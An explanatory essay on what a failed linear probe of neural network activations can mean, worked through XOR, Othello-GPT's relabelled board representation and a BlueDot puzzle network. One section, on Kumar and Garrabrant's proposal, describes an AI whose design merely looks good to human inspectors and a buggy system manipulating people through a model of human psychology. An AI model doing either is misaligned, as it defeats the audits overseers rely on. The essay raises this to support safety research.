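# Interpreting a failed linear probe: absent concepts and nonlinearly encoded ones

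## What a linear probe tests and what its failure can mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry a concept, such as the tense of a sentence, the presence of a dog in a photograph, or the mood of a speaker. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the concept well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. If the probe predicts badly, the network may lack the concept, or the probe may have failed for another reason.

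Researchers have not always distinguished those reasons. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, collects the conclusions that earlier authors drew from low scores. One group took low accuracy to suggest that the information "is not represented in the hidden state". Another denied that the network encoded the property at all, then softened this to "not encoded in a useful way".

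### Activations, layers and the probe

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one list for each token. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, written h below. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has 5,120 numbers, so we can picture it as a point in 5,120-dimensional space.

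To probe for a concept, a researcher collects examples with yes-or-no labels, runs the network on each and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits a classifier to perhaps 80% of the saved activations and measures its accuracy on the other 20%, which is called the held-out accuracy. Accuracy on the first portion is very little evidence that the activations encode the concept, because a linear probe with 5,120 inputs can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 5,121 examples, unless the points are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line.

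The usual linear probe is a logistic classifier:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all the numbers in the activation, b is a constant that sets the threshold, and p is the probe's probability of "yes". The probe predicts "yes" when p is above ½, that is, when w·h + b > 0. The points where w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and w is perpendicular to it.

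Training chooses w and b to give the correct labels high probability. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method and compared probes to thermometers, which measure a system without changing it. They also pointed out that fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. When a linear probe fails despite plentiful data, it is therefore probably because no flat boundary separates the classes well at that point in the network.

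Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the exact definition of the concept and the dataset. A claim that a linear probe failed needs to specify the same four things.

### Why no line separates XOR

The simplest concept that defeats a linear probe is XOR, "exactly one of the two is true". Take two features of a sentence: x₁ is 1 if the sentence contains the word "not" and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if Alice is the speaker and 0 otherwise. Suppose the activation consists of just these two numbers. The probe has to answer yes for two of the four possible points and no for the other two:

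| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | What the probe needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 0 | no | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold can satisfy all four rows.

A linear probe can compute other combinations, such as AND and OR. With both weights at 1, b = −1.5 gives AND and b = −0.5 gives OR. OR agrees with XOR on three of the four points, so if the four cases are equally common, a probe that computes OR is 75% accurate on XOR. Logistic training on the same four cases only reaches chance, because its best solution sets every weight to zero and assigns a probability of one half to every point.

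Adding dimensions does not by itself let a linear probe read XOR. If the network adds a fixed vector u to the activation h whenever x₁ is true and another vector v whenever x₂ is true, then w·h + b is still a constant plus a multiple of x₁ plus a multiple of x₂. The same contradiction follows whether h has two dimensions or 5,120. An additional component that depends on both features jointly does help. XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so if the network also writes the product x₁x₂ along a separate direction, a linear probe can read XOR without error.

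A nonlinear probe can compute the missing term itself. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the standard unit of a small multilayer network, or MLP. Then r(x₁ + x₂) − 2r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals XOR on all four points, so a probe with just two such units can compute XOR even if the network under study never combined the two features.

Linear probes can still detect XORs in real language models. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, expected them to fail at this. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer-14 activations at the final full stop. The probes classified almost perfectly whether a statement was either labelled "Alice:" or negated, but not both, although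 that combination serves no evident purpose in the model.

Commenters on the post proposed that the model computes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, and that in a space of thousands of dimensions a probe can pick up this small, regular difference, which would act as an accidental product term. Another commenter, working with a different model, got above 90% accuracy on each feature separately but at most 75% on their XOR, which a probe could reach by computing OR instead. The proof covers only what a probe can read from the two features alone, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a given network represents anything more.

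### Four explanations for a failed probe

A held-out score near chance is compatible with four different states of affairs.

1. Missing information. The activations do not differ in any systematic way between examples with the concept and examples without it, so no probe of any kind could beat guessing. In a language model of the GPT type this can happen at a token that comes before the decisive word, because an activation there depends only on the text so far.
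2. Uncombined ingredients. The activations carry simpler features from which one could work out the concept, and the network never works it out.
3. Nonlinear encoding. The network has worked out the concept and holds it in an arrangement that no flat boundary divides, for instance with the "yes" cases in a band between two regions of "no".
4. A faulty test. The concept is linearly readable, but the researcher chose the wrong label, layer or token, or trained the probe badly. Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of a board game, looked like a case of nonlinear encoding until a change of label made linear probes succeed.

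A faulty test is the easiest of these explanations to rule out, so it makes sense to check for one first. The natural next step is to train a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may either encode the concept nonlinearly or hold only the ingredients for it, since the probe may have combined them itself.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a probe gap as an MLP's accuracy minus a linear method's accuracy, and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The measurement doesn't justify that conclusion, partly because the paper's linear accuracy comes from the logit lens. The logit lens applies the network's own final output step to an intermediate activation, whereas a linear probe learns its own direction. A concept could therefore show a large gap even if an ordinary linear probe can easily read it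 along a direction the output step ignores.

When the nonlinear probe also fails, the information is more likely to be missing. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for merging the activations of many tokens into one, compared linear and MLP probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Concepts that were hard for the linear probe, many of them syntactic, stayed near chance for the MLP. The paper concludes that this rules out a more expressive probe finding them, but the result rules this out only for that MLP on those merged activations. Both probes would also fail if merging had removed the concept or if the labels captured it badly.

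*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested whether information on contradictions, which a linear probe could no longer recover in a model's late layers, was still encoded there nonlinearly. This seems unlikely, because an MLP with 128 hidden units had an error rate of 83.4%, against 86.1% for the linear probe. The paper acknowledges that the signal might still be present but masked by stronger, irrelevant activity, or spread thinly over many directions.

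Error rates that high are odd if the label has two equally common values, because guessing would be wrong only half the time. Reversing the answers of a probe that is wrong 86% of the time would make it right 86% of the time. Marks got below-chance scores in some of his own runs and traced them to how he had split a small, balanced dataset. If statements about India are mostly true in the training portion, they must be mostly false in the test portion, so a probe that has learned to treat "India" as a sign of truth does worse than chance. A score well below chance is therefore a reason to suspect the test before drawing conclusions about the network.

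### Two senses of "absent"

Calling a concept "absent" can mean two different things. It can mean that the activations contain no information about the concept, so no method could use them to improve a guess about it. It can also mean that the network neither computes nor uses the concept, although an outsider may still be able to extract information about it from the activations.

Alain and Bengio explain that data can contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. A layer can only transform what it receives, so a later layer's activations never contain more information about the picture than the picture itself did. Formally, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Yet when they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the category of object in a photograph, a linear probe on the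 raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and the error fell almost steadily with depth to 31% at the last block. The pixels already contained all the information, and the network transformed it into a form that a linear probe could use.

A linear probe can fail on raw pixels even though they contain the information needed to identify the concept, because nothing has yet combined that information. The presence of information is therefore a weak standard. Any concept that a person can judge from an image is present in its pixels, and a probe powerful enough to extract it from them would be a second image classifier. When somebody asks whether a network "has" a concept, the interesting question is usually whether the network computes and uses it.

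Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the step from input to activation) from its use (the step from activation to output), and note that a probe tests only formation. Even then, a successful probe can mislead. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network for recognising handwritten digits reduced a linear probe's error from 8% to 2% while the weights were still random, so the improvement did not come from anything the network had learned.

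*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch for function vectors. Researchers extract these directions while a model performs a task, such as naming a country's capital, then add them to its activations in another run to make it perform the task again. In ten combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked even though linear readouts could not find the answer in the model's ordinary activations. A two-layer MLP found the answer in five of the ten.

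So later layers may still respond to the relevant signal even when both kinds of probe fail. But those five shouldn't be counted as hidden concepts, because the experimenters supplied the vector from outside. The later layers can respond to it, but the model may not produce anything like it on its own.

A probe may also fail because the knowledge is tacit, a possibility that Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might always move its knights correctly without storing the rule for knights anywhere, because its many small circuits jointly produce the right behaviour. A probe tests for a stored value, and in this case there may be none, whether linearly encoded or not. It would still be strange to report that the program lacks the rule.

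### The linear representation hypothesis

People who conclude from a failed linear probe that a concept is absent usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea comes from work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities such as "king" minus "queen" roughly equaling "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. But even this evidence varied with the set of analogies tested. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

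The current formulation of the linear representation hypothesis comes from a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues on small artificial networks. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify choosing linear tools but do not test it.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong form all or the vast majority are. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. He argued mainly against an even stronger view, which adds that every direction has a single meaning people can understand. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should simply have called that view wrong.

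How to interpret a failed probe depends largely on which of the two forms is true. If the strong form is true without exception, any feature the network uses has a direction, and a well-trained linear probe in the right place should find it. A failure there is then good evidence that the concept is not among the network's features. Under the weak form, that inference doesn't hold, because the concept may be one of the exceptions. Researchers have documented exceptions, and Lee and colleagues cite a case close to everyday probing. White and colleagues (2021) recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear kernel probe than with comparable linear ones.

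The argument from the strong form also has a gap, because a feature can have a direction and still be hard for a linear probe to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims, that the network stores features along directions and that a linear readout can recover them. A network can store far more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once, but the stored directions then overlap and interfere. If at most k of m features are active, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough for a nonlinear method to recover them, but that guarantee does not extend to linear readouts.

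One practical argument for linear probes is that the next layer begins by forming weighted sums, so the network can pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can read. Another is the worry, which Belinkov quotes from Hupkes and colleagues, that a more powerful probe may infer features the network does not use. These are good reasons to trust a linear probe's success more than a nonlinear probe's, but they give much less reason to conclude from a linear probe's failure that a concept is absent.

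### Who needs a verdict of absence

Most probing studies look for concepts that researchers hope to find, but one line of thought in AI safety requires looking for concepts that they hope are absent. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged researchers to put more effort into advanced AI systems that work without models of what people want, approve of or would do.

Kumar and Garrabrant's leading example is a system that designs a mass transit network for a city. If people inspect the design and like it, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good, provided the system has no information about human judgement. But if the system has learned what people approve of, the design may only look good, and the inspection is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs, because a faulty system is better placed to manipulate people if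 it has an accurate model of human psychology.

They conceded that it is hard to keep a system from learning models of humans. A transit problem is about people, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever wrote them. A developer who wanted to claim that such a system had no model of people would have to show that the model was absent, and a failed linear probe for belief or emotion would be an obvious first piece of evidence. The proposal does not include such a test.

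Such a test would have to establish different things for each of the two worries. The worry about audits arises when a model of human judgement shapes the system's outputs, so the developer would need to show that the network does not compute and use one. For bugs, Kumar and Garrabrant want more, namely low mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences. A network that held all the ingredients of a human model without combining them might meet the audit requirement but would still fail this stricter one.

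## Checking the labels, with Othello-GPT as the case

A linear probe can fail because the researcher gave it the wrong labels. The best-documented example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue games of Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they concluded from their probes that the network stored the board nonlinearly. A few months later, linear probes with different labels read the same board almost perfectly.

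In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its current colour depends on much of the game since it was placed. It is much easier to work out whether a square is occupied, because discs never leave the board.

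### The network and the first probes

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, and each activation has 512 numbers. Its input is the list of squares played so far, such as D3, E3. Its vocabulary has one token for each of the 60 playable squares (the four in the centre start out occupied). Li and colleagues gave the network no rules and no picture of the board. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves, which they call the synthetic data, and another on games from Othello championships.

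The synthetic-data copy learned to play legally. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation after the latest move. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The error rates at the best layer for each probe were:

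| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network on synthetic games barely helped the linear probe, but it cut the MLP's error from about one square in four to about one in sixty. The untrained network is an important control. If the MLP could work out the board from the moves on its own, it should have done well on the untrained network too, since even random layers preserve some information about the moves.

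Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This was a reasonable interpretation of the results, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds to check that the differences weren't noise.

### Editing the board through the nonlinear probe

They also tested whether the network used what the MLP had found, by changing the activations during a run and checking which moves it predicted next. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation h in small steps:

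h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

Here L is the probe's loss, which is high when the probe's output differs from the desired board, and α is the size of a step. Each step raises the probability the probe assigns to E6 being black. Later layers can undo a single edit because they also use unedited activations from earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

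If the network uses the edited information, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board. For a board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 positions that can occur in real games, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

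So the network used information about the board, and only the nonlinear probe of the two could recover it. That looked like strong evidence that the network encoded it nonlinearly.

### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes finding another explanation in March 2023 while looking at individual neurons. Some of them were active on every other move. One in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, but to the opposite colours on even-numbered ones. Since Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent in both cases, and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

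Nanda trained one linear probe on only the odd moves and another on only the even moves, and each was nearly perfect. The probe for odd moves also worked fairly well on even moves if he swapped its "black" and "white" answers, and the two probes' directions were almost exact opposites. This suggests that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than the disc's colour. In hindsight this makes more sense, because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts moves for both can reuse the same calculations.

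Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tested this systematically on the original network trained on synthetic data in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They relabelled each disc as MINE if it belonged to the player about to move and YOURS if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% with the colour labels to 99.6% with the new ones, above the 98.7% that an MLP reached on colour.

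The new labels also made editing simpler. To give a disc to the other player, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's MINE or YOURS direction to the activation at each layer, without gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc by adding the EMPTY direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

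Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer network of their own and found nearly the same pattern. The table gives each paper's best accuracy across layers, with the error rates of the first paper converted to accuracies:

| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
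| Black/white/empty, MLP | 98.3% | 98.7% | – |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear | – | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues probed the same network but reported slightly different figures for colour. Their linear probe results differ by 4.6 points, which is too much to come from random seeds, since the standard deviation across the 100 repeated runs was below 0.1 points. Differences in the games or in how the two groups trained their probes are a more likely cause. The gap is still small compared with the 20 points or more that the new labels add.

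### Why a linear probe on colour scores about 76%

The colour of a disc is the XOR of two things, whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Disc belongs to the player about to move | black | white |
| Disc belongs to the opponent | white | black |

As a formula, this is c = m × t, where c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, m is +1 for MINE and −1 for YOURS, and t is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Both c and m are 0 for an empty square. A linear probe can't multiply m by t, so it fails here for the same reason as with "not" and "Alice" in the previous section.

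Both ingredients are easy to recover separately. The relabelled probes recover m, and in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a linear probe that predicted which colour moves next with above 99% accuracy. The network also uses the turn. When Baldwin added the "black to play" direction in an early layer on white's turn, most of the network's board representation changed to match, and it predicted mostly moves that were legal for black.

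A linear probe for colour can still read whether a square is occupied, because that doesn't depend on whose turn it is. Suppose that the probe recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc. About 53% of squares are empty and 47% are occupied, so its expected accuracy is

0.53 + 0.47 × ½ ≈ 0.76

This is close to what all three papers found. A linear probe that read whose turn it was could do slightly better, because the player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one, and so has more discs on average. In principle, a linear probe could get three of the four cases in the table right, which would bring total accuracy to about 88% if the cases were equally common. But logistic training settles on fifty-fifty predictions, as it does for any balanced XOR.

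An MLP can do the multiplication itself. Writing r(z) for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, as before,

r(m + t) + r(−m − t) − r(m − t) − r(t − m) = 2mt

for every combination of m and t that can occur, including m = 0. Four hidden units per square are therefore enough to turn ownership and turn into colour. Nanda speculated that the original nonlinear probe had learned to compute this XOR, and the formula shows that it easily could have.

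The MLP probe showed that one can recover the whole board from the activations. But its advantage over the linear probe could come from a multiplication that the MLP computed, so the advantage was not good evidence that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

The gradient edits also couldn't show whether the network stored the board linearly, because they could succeed either way. Within a single position, t is fixed, so changing a disc from white to black is the same as switching it between MINE and YOURS. Gradient descent could do that by moving the activation along the linear MINE/YOURS direction.

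How to classify the failure depends on the question. The colour probe was a faulty test of whether Othello-GPT tracks the board, because it used the wrong labels. If the question is instead whether the network represents the fact that F5 is black, the best description is probably uncombined ingredients. The network represents the owner of the disc and the player to move, but none of these experiments shows that it combines them into a colour, and it doesn't need the colour to predict legal moves.

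### A procedure for relabelling

The same check is worth making whenever a linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same activations. The only new data it needs is a second set of labels.

1. List the variables that could flip the label. A label often presupposes a point of view, and the network may use another. For Othello the relevant variable is the player to move. For text, candidates include who is speaking, whether the sentence is negated, and whether the label describes the speaker or the person addressed.
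2. Check whether a probe can read each variable from the activations. If they don't carry a variable, it can't be one of the ingredients that the nonlinear probe has combined.
3. Condition on each variable in turn. Split the examples by its value and train a fresh linear probe within each part. A jump in accuracy, such as the one on odd moves in Othello, suggests that the variable was hiding a linear representation.
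4. Try each probe on the other part. If its answers are mostly wrong there and become mostly right when reversed, the variable flips the label. If they are near chance either way, the network may use unrelated directions in the two conditions, and reversing the labels won't fix that.
5. Define the new label for all examples and retrain one linear probe on everything. Test it on examples that played no part in choosing the label.

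Suppose a network reads a conversation in which exactly one of Alice and Bob is angry, and tracks whether the current speaker is angry. The label "Alice is angry" agrees with the network's variable when Alice speaks and is its opposite when Bob speaks. A linear probe for Alice's anger could fail on lines from both speakers even if the speaker and the speaker's mood were both perfectly readable, but a probe trained only on Alice's lines would succeed.

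Researchers need to define the variable carefully in step 1. Baldwin points out that an Othello player with no legal move has to pass, after which the players swap odd and even moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes labels that code the turn by whether the move number is odd or even. After a pass, those labels would be wrong for every disc on the board until the next pass. Passes are rare enough in Othello that this hardly affects the averages, but in a dataset where the equivalent of a pass is common, it could hide the effect completely.

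Conditioning on one variable at a time can also miss a flip that depends on two. If a label is the product of three variables, c = m × t × s, then fixing t leaves m × s and fixing s leaves m × t. Both are still XORs, so a linear probe still fails. One has to condition on both t and s to reveal the linear representation of m. With ten candidate variables there are 45 pairs to try, and each subset contains only about a quarter of the data, so a thorough search quickly comes to require a lot of compute and data.

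Looking inside the network can shorten the list of variables to test. Nanda started from neurons he saw firing on alternate moves rather than from a list, and the obvious thing that alternates in Othello is whose turn it is.

### Later tests and criticism

A new label needs a new baseline because relabelling may have made the task easier, as it did to some extent in Othello. A disc first belongs to whoever placed it, and players normally alternate, so a network can predict the disc's owner fairly well from how many moves ago it was placed, without working out any flips. In the experiment by Hazineh and colleagues, the linear probe already scored 90.8% after the first layer. The rise to 99.5% in later layers is better evidence that the network tracks the board carefully than the comparison with 75.8% for the colour labels.

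The control that Nanda and colleagues used, a linear probe on an untrained network, is of limited help. They report at most 37% accuracy for it, but answering "empty" every time would give about 53% on the original data, so something about that probe or its evaluation must have been unusual. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, the score achievable from a chosen set of simple inputs. For the new labels, a suitable floor would be the accuracy of guessing each disc's owner from who placed it, ignoring flips.

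Even if a linear probe succeeds after relabelling, the network may not use what the probe reads. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with as few as one layer, and the smallest still played legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the relabelled board from a one-layer network, but editing the board representation didn't change the predicted moves in the expected way. In their eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though the probe was about as accurate there as in any other layer.

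Baldwin found that simple linear edits often worked almost perfectly, but an edit that changed the disc on A1 from white to black also changed the disc on B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. It is unclear whether the network mixes the two squares or the probe learned to use one as a clue to the other.

In another experiment, Baldwin trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on the original network, which was not trained on such games, still reached 93%. The probe therefore probably relied mostly on the visible arrangement of discs. Edits along the probe's directions sometimes changed the most likely move, but never fully reversed the preference.

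*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network contains a second copy of the board by training a probe for each square, deleting the directions it used from the activations and training another. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper describes as random and takes as confirmation that the representation is unique. However, 33% is chance only if the three labels are equally common, and on ordinary positions a probe could beat it by always answering "empty". Even if the evaluation was balanced, the test only rules out a second copy that a linear probe can read, so a nonlinear copy might remain.

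Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and reveal nothing about how a network arranges information globally. Instead of probing, they trained seven language models on Othello, some with 7 billion parameters, and looked for linear maps that align one model's activations with another's. After alignment, the similarities between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%.

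Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the probing papers provide. That seems doubtful, because the alignment compares the models with one another, not with the board. Yuan and Søgaard also aligned versions trained on only 20,000 games. Of these, the models trained on synthetic games still made illegal top predictions 24% to 38% of the time, so whatever they had in common can't have been an accurate board. The paper also doesn't rerun the probe for mine and yours, so it leaves open whether the larger models encode the board linearly.

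A more serious criticism is that a network can have a nearly perfect readable board and still rely on memorised patterns. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) infer this in *From States to Dynamics* from work by Vafa and colleagues on the championship copy of Othello-GPT. That copy could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. But its readable board wasn't nearly perfect, since even the MLP misclassified 9.4% of the squares, and the synthetic-data copy didn't show the same inconsistency.

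Still, the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic data doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that the network uses shortcuts once few squares are empty.

### Whether relabelling makes the linear hypothesis unfalsifiable

A linear probe succeeded once the labels were changed, so the earlier probe's failure no longer counted against the linear representation hypothesis. If researchers may always change the labels, it is hard to see what failure could count against it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the relabelled probes as a sign that Othello-GPT organises information more intelligibly than researchers had feared, but the choice of labels also contributed to that result.

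Nanda and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a hypothetical model of physics in which one neuron encodes the squared distance between two objects. Someone who probes for distance will call the encoding nonlinear, but someone who probes for squared distance, which gravity depends on, will call it linear. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

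The objection is correct in the extreme case. Any direction in activation space sorts examples into those with high values and those with low ones. A researcher free to invent labels could name the two groups and report a linear feature, so the hypothesis that some label will work can't be falsified unless the choice of labels is limited.

The Othello result is much easier to defend. Anyone can compute the new labels from the rules of the game without looking at the activations. Together with whose turn it is, these labels determine every disc's colour, so the relabelling discarded no information about the board. The relabelling also led to predictions that could have been wrong. The probe trained only on odd moves could have stayed near 76%, the directions for odd and even moves could have been unrelated, and adding the MINE direction could have left the predicted moves unchanged.

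Nanda reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted before the result that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of the original paper's authors, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. Nanda calls the result moderate evidence for linear representations in general, and warns that Othello is far simpler than language.

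In later cases, researchers can guard against chance results by listing the candidate variables before conditioning on any of them and reporting how many they tried. With 20 candidates and a 5% significance threshold, one will succeed by chance on average, although chance wouldn't explain an improvement from 75% to 99.6% on a thousand held-out games. If a nonlinear probe still clearly beats a linear one within every listed condition, the linear probe's failure is evidence against a linear encoding, and researchers can reasonably ask what form the encoding takes instead.

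## Arrangements of activations that a linear probe cannot read

If relabelling doesn't close the gap between a linear and a nonlinear probe, the activations may be arranged so that no flat boundary can divide them. Researchers know of several such arrangements. A linear probe can read some of them with a small addition, such as a squared term, so it is useful to identify which one is present.

In several of these arrangements, the "yes" examples and the "no" examples have the same average activation. A logistic probe then learns nothing at all. If all its weights are zero, it gives every example the same probability, which is the share of "yes" examples in the training data. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is

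n₁(μ − μ₁)

where n₁ is the number of "yes" examples, μ₁ is their average activation and μ is the average over all examples. When the two classes have the same average, the slope is zero. Since the training problem is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and the probe ignores the activation.

A different line may still beat chance. For example, a line that computes OR classifies three of XOR's four cases correctly. The accuracies below are for the best line, so they are upper limits, and a trained probe can score much lower.

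### A band in the middle of an axis

Let z = w·h be an activation's position along some axis. In a band, the "yes" examples lie around a centre c, with "no" examples on both sides, so the answer is "yes" when

(z − c)² < r²

where r is half the width of the band. A network that represents temperature along one axis would hold "lukewarm" in this way, between cold and hot.

Suppose one class lies in a band centred at c along an axis z, and the other class lies on both sides of it. A linear probe has only one threshold on the axis, so it must group the band with one of the two sides. If half the examples lie in the band and a quarter on each side, the best threshold is 75% accurate. If the two sides are symmetrical, a logistic probe reaches only 50%. The simplest probe that succeeds takes the squared distance (z − c)² as an extra input and puts a threshold on it. The same method works in more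 dimensions, where the band becomes a disc or a ball.

In *Convergent Evolution*, a study of how language models represent numbers, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a theorem that no linear probe can beat chance if the classes have the same average. This is true of the logistic probes they train, but some other lines can beat chance on the band, even though its classes have the same average.

### A sign that flips with a second feature

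Let c be +1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let s be the same for a second, unrelated feature. The activations may hold the concept along an axis as

z = s × c

The concept is then the XOR of s and the sign of z, so a linear probe fails even if it can read s from another direction.

Multiplying by s again undoes the flip, since s × z = s² × c = c, so one product term is enough to recover c. A separate linear probe for each value of s also works, as it did for disc colour in Othello-GPT.

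### "Country" in the BlueDot puzzle network

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, published a puzzle about a small network with one feature that linear probes can't read. The network uses MiniLM, an existing sentence encoder, to turn a short text into 384 numbers. Five more layers then compute answers to eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions a food, a colour or a country. The activation after the second of these layers has 64 numbers.

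Linear probes on these activations read seven of the features with about 97% accuracy or better. For "country", two published solutions reported accuracies of 44.5% and 43%. Reversing the probe's predictions would give 57% at most, so flipped labels don't explain the failure. The network's output for country is still correct about 96% of the time. The later layers receive only these 64 numbers, so the information must be in them, and MLP probes recovered it with about the same accuracy as the network's output.

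Solvers described the arrangement as a band, as an XOR with food and as a bullseye in a plane. These descriptions are compatible, as one can see from idealised positions on a single axis:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No food | −2 | −1 |
| Food | +2 | +1 |

The sign of the position shows whether the text mentions food, so a linear probe can read food. Texts with a country are at −1 or 1, and texts without one are at −2 or 2. Both groups average 0, so a logistic probe for country learns nothing. Squaring the position gives 1 for every text with a country and 4 for every text without one, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. Multiplying the position by the sign for food also separates them, because it gives 1 for texts with a country and 2 for texts without one. On this axis, the band and the flipping sign are two descriptions of the same arrangement.

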